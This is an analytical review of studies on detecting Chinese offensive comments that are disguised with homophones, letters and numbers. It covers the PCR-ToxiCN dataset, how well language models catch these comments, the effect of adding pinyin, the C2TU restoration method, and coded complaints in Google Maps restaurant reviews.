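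Another comment reads 3子真多，你排第几个？ ("There are so many 3-zi. What number are you?"). The 3 (sān) stands for 傻 (shǎ) in 傻子 (shǎzi, "idiot"). The syllables differ in opening consonant, ending and tone. A matching rule that ignored tone and merged s with sh would still miss this substitution because of the n at the end of sān.

However, the paper's claim that earlier research overlooked near-homophones is wrong. Any program that ignores tone will produce them, and ToxiCloakCN, the test set by Xiao and colleagues, contains several.

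### What the collection contains

The researchers looked for four forms of substitution, in both offensive and inoffensive comments:

| Form | Offensive | Inoffensive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 169 | 183 | 李姐 (Lǐ jiě, "Sister Li") for 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") |
| Latin letters | 50 | 37 | SB for 傻逼 (shǎbī, "idiot") |
| Numbers | 13 | 19 | 88 (bābā) for 拜拜 (báibái, "bye-bye") |
| Mixed | 18 | 11 | 4万 (sì wàn, "40,000") for 死完 (sǐ wán, "all dead") |

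Three native speakers labelled each comment independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They agreed closely on which comments were offensive, scoring 0.815 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two project leads then checked the labels.

Because the inoffensive comments contain substitutions too, a model can't do well by treating every odd spelling as abuse.

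The collection is small, though, especially for numbers (32 comments) and mixed forms (29). With only 13 offensive number comments, catching one more raises recall by almost eight percentage points. The real range of disguises is probably wider, because the researchers dropped comments that were unclear without their context and could include only substitutions they recognised and comments the platform had left up.

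Some of the wording may not be the users' own either. To protect privacy and copyright, the researchers paraphrased longer comments and kept only very short ones word for word. They don't say how many they changed.

### How many insults the models missed

The researchers gave the five ordinary models a prompt with a definition of offensive content and a warning that the text might contain homophones. They also tried a version with an instruction to reason step by step. They gave a different prompt to o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which were trained to reason before answering. F1 in this table refers to the offensive comments alone.

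| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Inoffensive comments flagged (of 250) | F1 | F1, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 | 21 | 0.559 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 132 | 16 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 0.662 | 0.616 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 0.670 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 | not tested |

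Most of the errors were missed insults. Every model missed between 42% and 58% of the offensive comments, but none flagged more than about 15% of the inoffensive ones.

The paper reports o3-mini's 0.672 as the best F1, but F1 is a poor measure here. A program that flagged all 500 comments would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.667. That is higher than GPT-4o's F1, even though GPT-4o classified 71% of the comments correctly and the program would classify only 50% correctly. The order at the top is also uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B's reported precision (0.795) and recall (0.588) give an F1 of 0.676 instead of the reported 0.662, which would put it slightly ahead of o3-mini.

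The results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the substitutions, because the researchers didn't test the same comments with the original words restored. Some of the missed insults may have been too mild or indirect for the models to catch even with the original words.

The PCR-ToxiCN results also provide only weak evidence that real users' substitutions are harder to classify than program-generated ones. GPT-4o's F1 is 0.597 on PCR-ToxiCN and 0.727 on ToxiCloakCN, but the second figure is a macro-F1, which also counts performance on inoffensive posts. The errors in the table give GPT-4o a macro-F1 of 0.683 on PCR-ToxiCN, which is 0.044 lower than on ToxiCloakCN. That gap could easily come from differences in the posts, the prompts or the version of GPT-4o.

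### Why letters are easier to catch than characters

The models did much better on some forms than others. This table gives their F1 under the standard prompt and, for comparison, the F1 of a program that flags everything. The last two rows divide the same 500 comments by how closely the replacement matches the original sound.

| Comments | Flagging everything | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
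|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.649 | 0.439 | 0.528 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| Latin letters | 0.730 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.891 | 0.842 |
| Numbers | 0.578 | 0.526 | 0.769 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| Mixed | 0.766 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.875 | 0.710 |
| Exact homophones | 0.462 | 0.448 | 0.521 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| Near-homophones | 0.726 | 0.587 | 0.649 | 0.710 | 0.690 |

Character replacements were clearly harder than Latin letters. The paper doesn't give recall for each form, but the F1 scores put limits on it. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.891 on Latin letters, so it missed at most 9 of the 50 offensive comments (18%). Its scores on numbers and mixed forms allow at most 9 more misses combined. The rest of its misses must have been character replacements, so it missed at least half of those.

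Guo and colleagues suggest that character replacements disrupt the meaning of the text. Another likely reason is that they are harder to detect than Latin letters, which stand out in a Chinese sentence and can signal a hidden word. 沸 and 厦 are ordinary characters, so if they fit the sentence, nothing shows that the writer meant something else.

Familiarity probably matters too. "SB" is a very common abbreviation, and a model will have seen it as an insult many times in training. The program that Yang and colleagues used abbreviated whatever toxic word a post contained, including words that people rarely abbreviate, and the models tested caught only 57% of the results on average. Real users have to choose abbreviations that readers already know, so the initials they write may be easier for models to detect than the ones a program makes.

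### Are near-homophones the main disguise?

Guo and colleagues write that audits of large Chinese social media collections have shown that users avoid detection mainly by writing near-homophones. The only source they cite is the Weibo study by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues, which doesn't contain such an audit. That study says that activists had used homophones "in limited cases" and then presents a program to generate more of them.

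PCR-ToxiCN itself is better evidence. The annotators classified 370 of the 500 comments as near-homophones, including 211 of the 250 offensive ones (84%). Some of these comments use letters or numbers, where it's less clear what counts as the same sound. But even if all 81 offensive comments with letters, numbers or mixed forms are among the 211, that leaves 130 of the 169 offensive character replacements (77%).

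This doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer near-homophones. In the small sample from the list of common characters, about 69% of the characters with the same toneless pinyin as a given character had a different tone, so writers who ignored tone would produce mostly near-homophones.

The paper's introduction also says that near-homophones are much harder to detect, but every model in the table had a higher F1 on near-homophones than on exact ones. The researchers attribute this to the small number of exact homophones. A better explanation is that F1 tends to be higher when more of the comments are offensive, and 57% of the comments with near-homophones were offensive, compared with only 30% of those with exact homophones. Flagging every comment as offensive would give an F1 of 0.726 on near-homophones and 0.462 on exact ones, so the results don't show which kind is harder to detect.

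### The building that was sheltered from the wind

Asking the five ordinary models to reason step by step lowered each one's F1. Each missed 13 to 30 more offensive comments, although the two larger Qwen2.5 models also flagged far fewer inoffensive ones.

One of the comments, for example, is 这大厦避风了 (zhè dàshà bìfēng le), which literally means "this building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds almost the same as 这大傻逼疯了 (zhè dà shǎbī fēng le, "this big idiot has gone crazy"). The pun also moves the word boundaries. The insult 傻逼 ("idiot") sounds like the second syllable of 大厦 ("building") followed by the first syllable of 避风 ("shelter from the wind"). A program that replaces one word at a time would be unlikely to produce this pun.

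GPT-4o described the sentence as an ordinary statement with no obvious insult and no personal attacks or vulgar language. It then reported finding no homophones or special symbols with an offensive meaning, and labelled the comment inoffensive. Qwen2.5-32B gave a similar explanation.

The prompt warned both models about homophones, but neither sounded out the sentence in its explanation. Once a model reads the sentence literally, each further step only confirms that the literal meaning is harmless. Having to justify a verdict may also make a model less likely to flag a comment when it can't identify the insult, which would fit the drop in false alarms.

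These results come from one prompt, which asked the models to reason but didn't suggest how, so they don't show that reasoning is harmful in general. The reasoning model QwQ-32B missed 12 fewer offensive comments than Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. A prompt that told models to write out the pronunciation and look for other words with that sound would have been a fairer test.

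### The dispute over added pinyin

A model given the pinyin has less of this work to do. Without tones, the building sentence and the insult are both written "zhe da sha bi feng le". When Guo and colleagues added toneless pinyin to each comment, F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.651 for GPT-4o and from 0.627 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-32B. They present this as a correction to Xiao and colleagues, who had concluded that adding pinyin made models worse.

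The two studies disagree less than this suggests. GPT-4o is the only model they have in common, and it improved in both:

| | Xiao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 4,582, with homophones chosen by a program | 500, with substitutions written by users |
| Other models given pinyin | three smaller ones, trained on COLD | Qwen2.5-32B, with no extra training |
| Definition of "offensive" in the prompt | no | yes |
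| Warning about homophones in the prompt | no | only in the version without pinyin |
| GPT-4o's macro-F1, without and with pinyin | 0.727, 0.741 | 0.683, 0.717 |

The last row uses Chinese instructions for both studies, and the figures for Guo and colleagues are calculated from their error counts. The gain was 0.014 in the first study and 0.034 in the second.

None of the three smaller models improved with pinyin, perhaps because they were too small to use it or because of how they were trained. Like the classifier with pinyin vectors in the Argot study, they were trained on ordinary text, where relying on pinyin brings little benefit.

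In the later study, the prompt without pinyin warned that the text might contain homophones, but the prompt with pinyin did not. If the warning helps, the study understates the benefit of pinyin. But mentioning pinyin may lead a model to consider pronunciation, so some of the improvement could come from the instruction rather than the added text. Separating these effects would have required a prompt that told the model to consider pronunciation without supplying the pinyin.

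The improvement was also small in absolute terms. GPT-4o missed 16 fewer of the 250 offensive comments (125 instead of 141) but raised three more false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B missed 14 fewer (105 instead of 119) but raised two more false alarms.

Whether chance could explain this depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. If pinyin changed GPT-4o's answer on 30 offensive comments, 23 for the better and 7 for the worse, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it changed 100 answers, 58 for the better and 42 for the worse, chance is quite plausible. A real effect is more likely because both models improved.

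The claim in the paper's abstract that pinyin recovers "much of the lost accuracy" is too strong. The study didn't test the undisguised comments, so it couldn't measure how much accuracy was lost to the substitutions. Adding pinyin reduced the number of missed insults by only about one in nine, and GPT-4o still missed half of all the insults. In the study by Yang and colleagues, which is only roughly comparable, GPT-4o caught 81% of undisguised toxic posts. If it would have caught the same share here, the substitutions lowered its detection rate by about 38 percentage points and pinyin restored about six. The abstract's claim is true only of the accuracy lost by using step-by-step prompting, which going back to the ordinary prompt would also have recovered.

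Added pinyin can help only to a limited extent. Software that converts text to pinyin normally leaves Latin letters and numbers unchanged, so "3子" becomes "3 zi", which adds no information about the 3. Pinyin also doesn't show which of the many words with a given sound the writer meant. Instead of adding pinyin to the prompt, Wu and colleagues trained models on pairs of original and altered posts, which helped more but requires thousands of examples.

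### Using sound to find candidates and context to choose

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, use pinyin in a different way. Their program, C2TU, looks for stretches of text that sound like a known toxic word and then has a language model decide whether the toxic word fits the sentence better. The program's output is the restored text, which a moderator or classifier can then judge. It works in four steps:

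1. It links characters that sound alike. The rule ignores tone, accepts any reading of a character with several, and merges n with l, z with zh, c with ch, s with sh, and endings in -n with those in -ng.
2. It compares every stretch of the text with a list of toxic words. A stretch matches if it has the same number of characters as the listed word and each character has a link to its counterpart.
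3. A language model estimates how probable the sentence is with the original characters and with the toxic word in their place.
4. If any toxic words make the sentence more probable, the program puts in the one with the largest gain. It then recalculates the others, because the context has changed, and repeats this until no replacement makes the sentence more probable.

Suppose that w is the stretch of text, l is the listed word, and X and X′ are the whole sentence before and after the replacement. The researchers want to compare how well w and l fit the surrounding text. The probability of the surrounding text is the same in both cases and cancels out, which leaves a comparison of whole sentences:

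log P(w | surrounding text) − log P(l | surrounding text) = log P(X) − log P(X′)

If the result is negative, l fits better. Most large language models predict each word only from the words before it, but the probability of the whole sentence also reflects the words after the replacement.

For example, 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll", someone who argues for the sake of it) under the first two steps. In 房间很干净 ("the room is very clean"), replacing 干净 with 杠精 produces nonsense, so the program keeps 干净.

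The second stage is essential, because matching by sound produces so many false matches. In a test on disguised posts from ToxiCN, about 260 of every 10,000 characters were part of a disguise. These are the results with and without the language model:

| Method | Disguised characters found | Ordinary characters changed (per 10,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 93% | 1,874 | 11% |
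| Matching, then BERT | 60% | 29 | 84% |
| Matching, then Baichuan2-7B | 69% | 18 | 91% |

Using Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese language model from 2023, C2TU reached an F1 of 70% on a stricter test, which required it to restore every disguised character in a sentence and change nothing else. A spelling correction program reached 41%, and GPT-4o, given only an instruction to correct the disguised words, reached 16%.

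Newer language models did not improve the results much. With a Qwen3.5 model, C2TU found and changed disguised characters slightly more reliably but chose the right original character less often. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method matters more than the language model.

The test favoured C2TU because the disguised words came from ToxiCN's list of offensive terms, and the program matched the posts against a cleaned-up version of the same list. That is why matching alone found 93% of the disguised characters. The program would miss an insult that isn't on the list, however it was spelled, and the researchers acknowledge that they designed it for known terms.

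They also used a dictionary to make the substitutions, so the objection that real users are more inventive applies here. They didn't test C2TU on PCR-ToxiCN. The program would probably restore 沸物 to 废物, since 沸物 isn't a normal word. It couldn't restore "SB" or "3子", because it links only Chinese characters. It would probably also miss the building sentence. Replacing 厦避 with 傻逼 leaves 这大傻逼风了 ("this big idiot wind"), which is less natural than the original. The sentence makes sense as an insult only if 风 ("wind") also becomes 疯 ("crazy").

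Well-known disguises could cause the opposite problem. The paper notes that people now write 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") more often than 垃圾 ("rubbish") on social media. A language model that has often seen 辣鸡 used as an insult may treat it as normal text and leave it unchanged. A platform can easily fix this by adding 辣鸡 to its list.

Some of C2TU's errors also show that restoring a word can remove the insult. One post used 女拳 (nǚquán, "women's fists"), a mocking pun on 女权 (nǚquán, "women's rights"), and then 男拳 ("men's fists") in reply. After the test disguised these words again, C2TU produced the versions with "rights", which are normal spellings but lose the pun that made the post insulting.

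### Coded complaints on Google Maps

People also use these disguises to criticise a business so that neither the owner nor a translation program understands the criticism. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied such messages in Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. The title comes from 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī, "not tasty"), which sounds like 报吃 (bào chī, literally "newspaper eat") when said quickly. Some reviewers write "newspaper eat" in English.

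The researchers read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%). To find more, they made a dictionary of the coded expressions, searched a much larger collection for them, added any new ones, and repeated the search until they found no more. The final dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded.

Most of the coded expressions are based on sound, and many use the same kinds of substitution as insults do. They include exact and near-homophones, pinyin, initials and emoji. For example, a chicken emoji with a chilli can stand for 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken"), which sounds like 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"). Coded reviews had lower ratings on average, but many of the substitutions don't hide anything. The most common, 滴 (dī, "drip") for 的 (de, a grammatical word), occurs 102 times and just sounds cute.

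Although the search method favours expressions that people repeat, 111 of the 184 different expressions occur only once, which suggests that a word list would miss many others.

The researchers asked five models to say whether each review contained coded language, with a definition and examples in the prompt:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
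| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The first three models, all from 2025, found at least 79% of the coded reviews. This is much higher than the recall on PCR-ToxiCN, but the task was easier in one respect because the models only had to notice a code, not work out whether its meaning was offensive. The table also provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

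Precision would probably be far lower on ordinary reviews, because so few of them are coded. If the test used the whole collection, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged about 212 of the 6,844 uncoded reviews, or 3.1%. At that rate, in 100,000 typical restaurant reviews, it would find about 280 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The true precision may be higher, since some of the uncoded reviews were in the collection only because they had looked suspicious.

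Unlike PCR-ToxiCN, the study also compares model performance on coded and decoded text. The models predicted each review's star rating, first from the coded text and then from the same text with the codes replaced by their meaning. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual number of stars.

| Model | Coded reviews | Same reviews, decoded | Uncoded reviews |
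|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

All five models did worse on coded reviews than on uncoded ones, but the codes caused only part of the gap. Decoding the text helped the two smallest models a lot and GPT-5-mini somewhat. It made almost no difference to Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2, so those models either already understood the codes that mattered or could judge the rating from the rest of the review. DeepSeek-V3.2's error was still much higher on the decoded reviews than on the uncoded ones, so something other than the codes made these reviews hard to rate.
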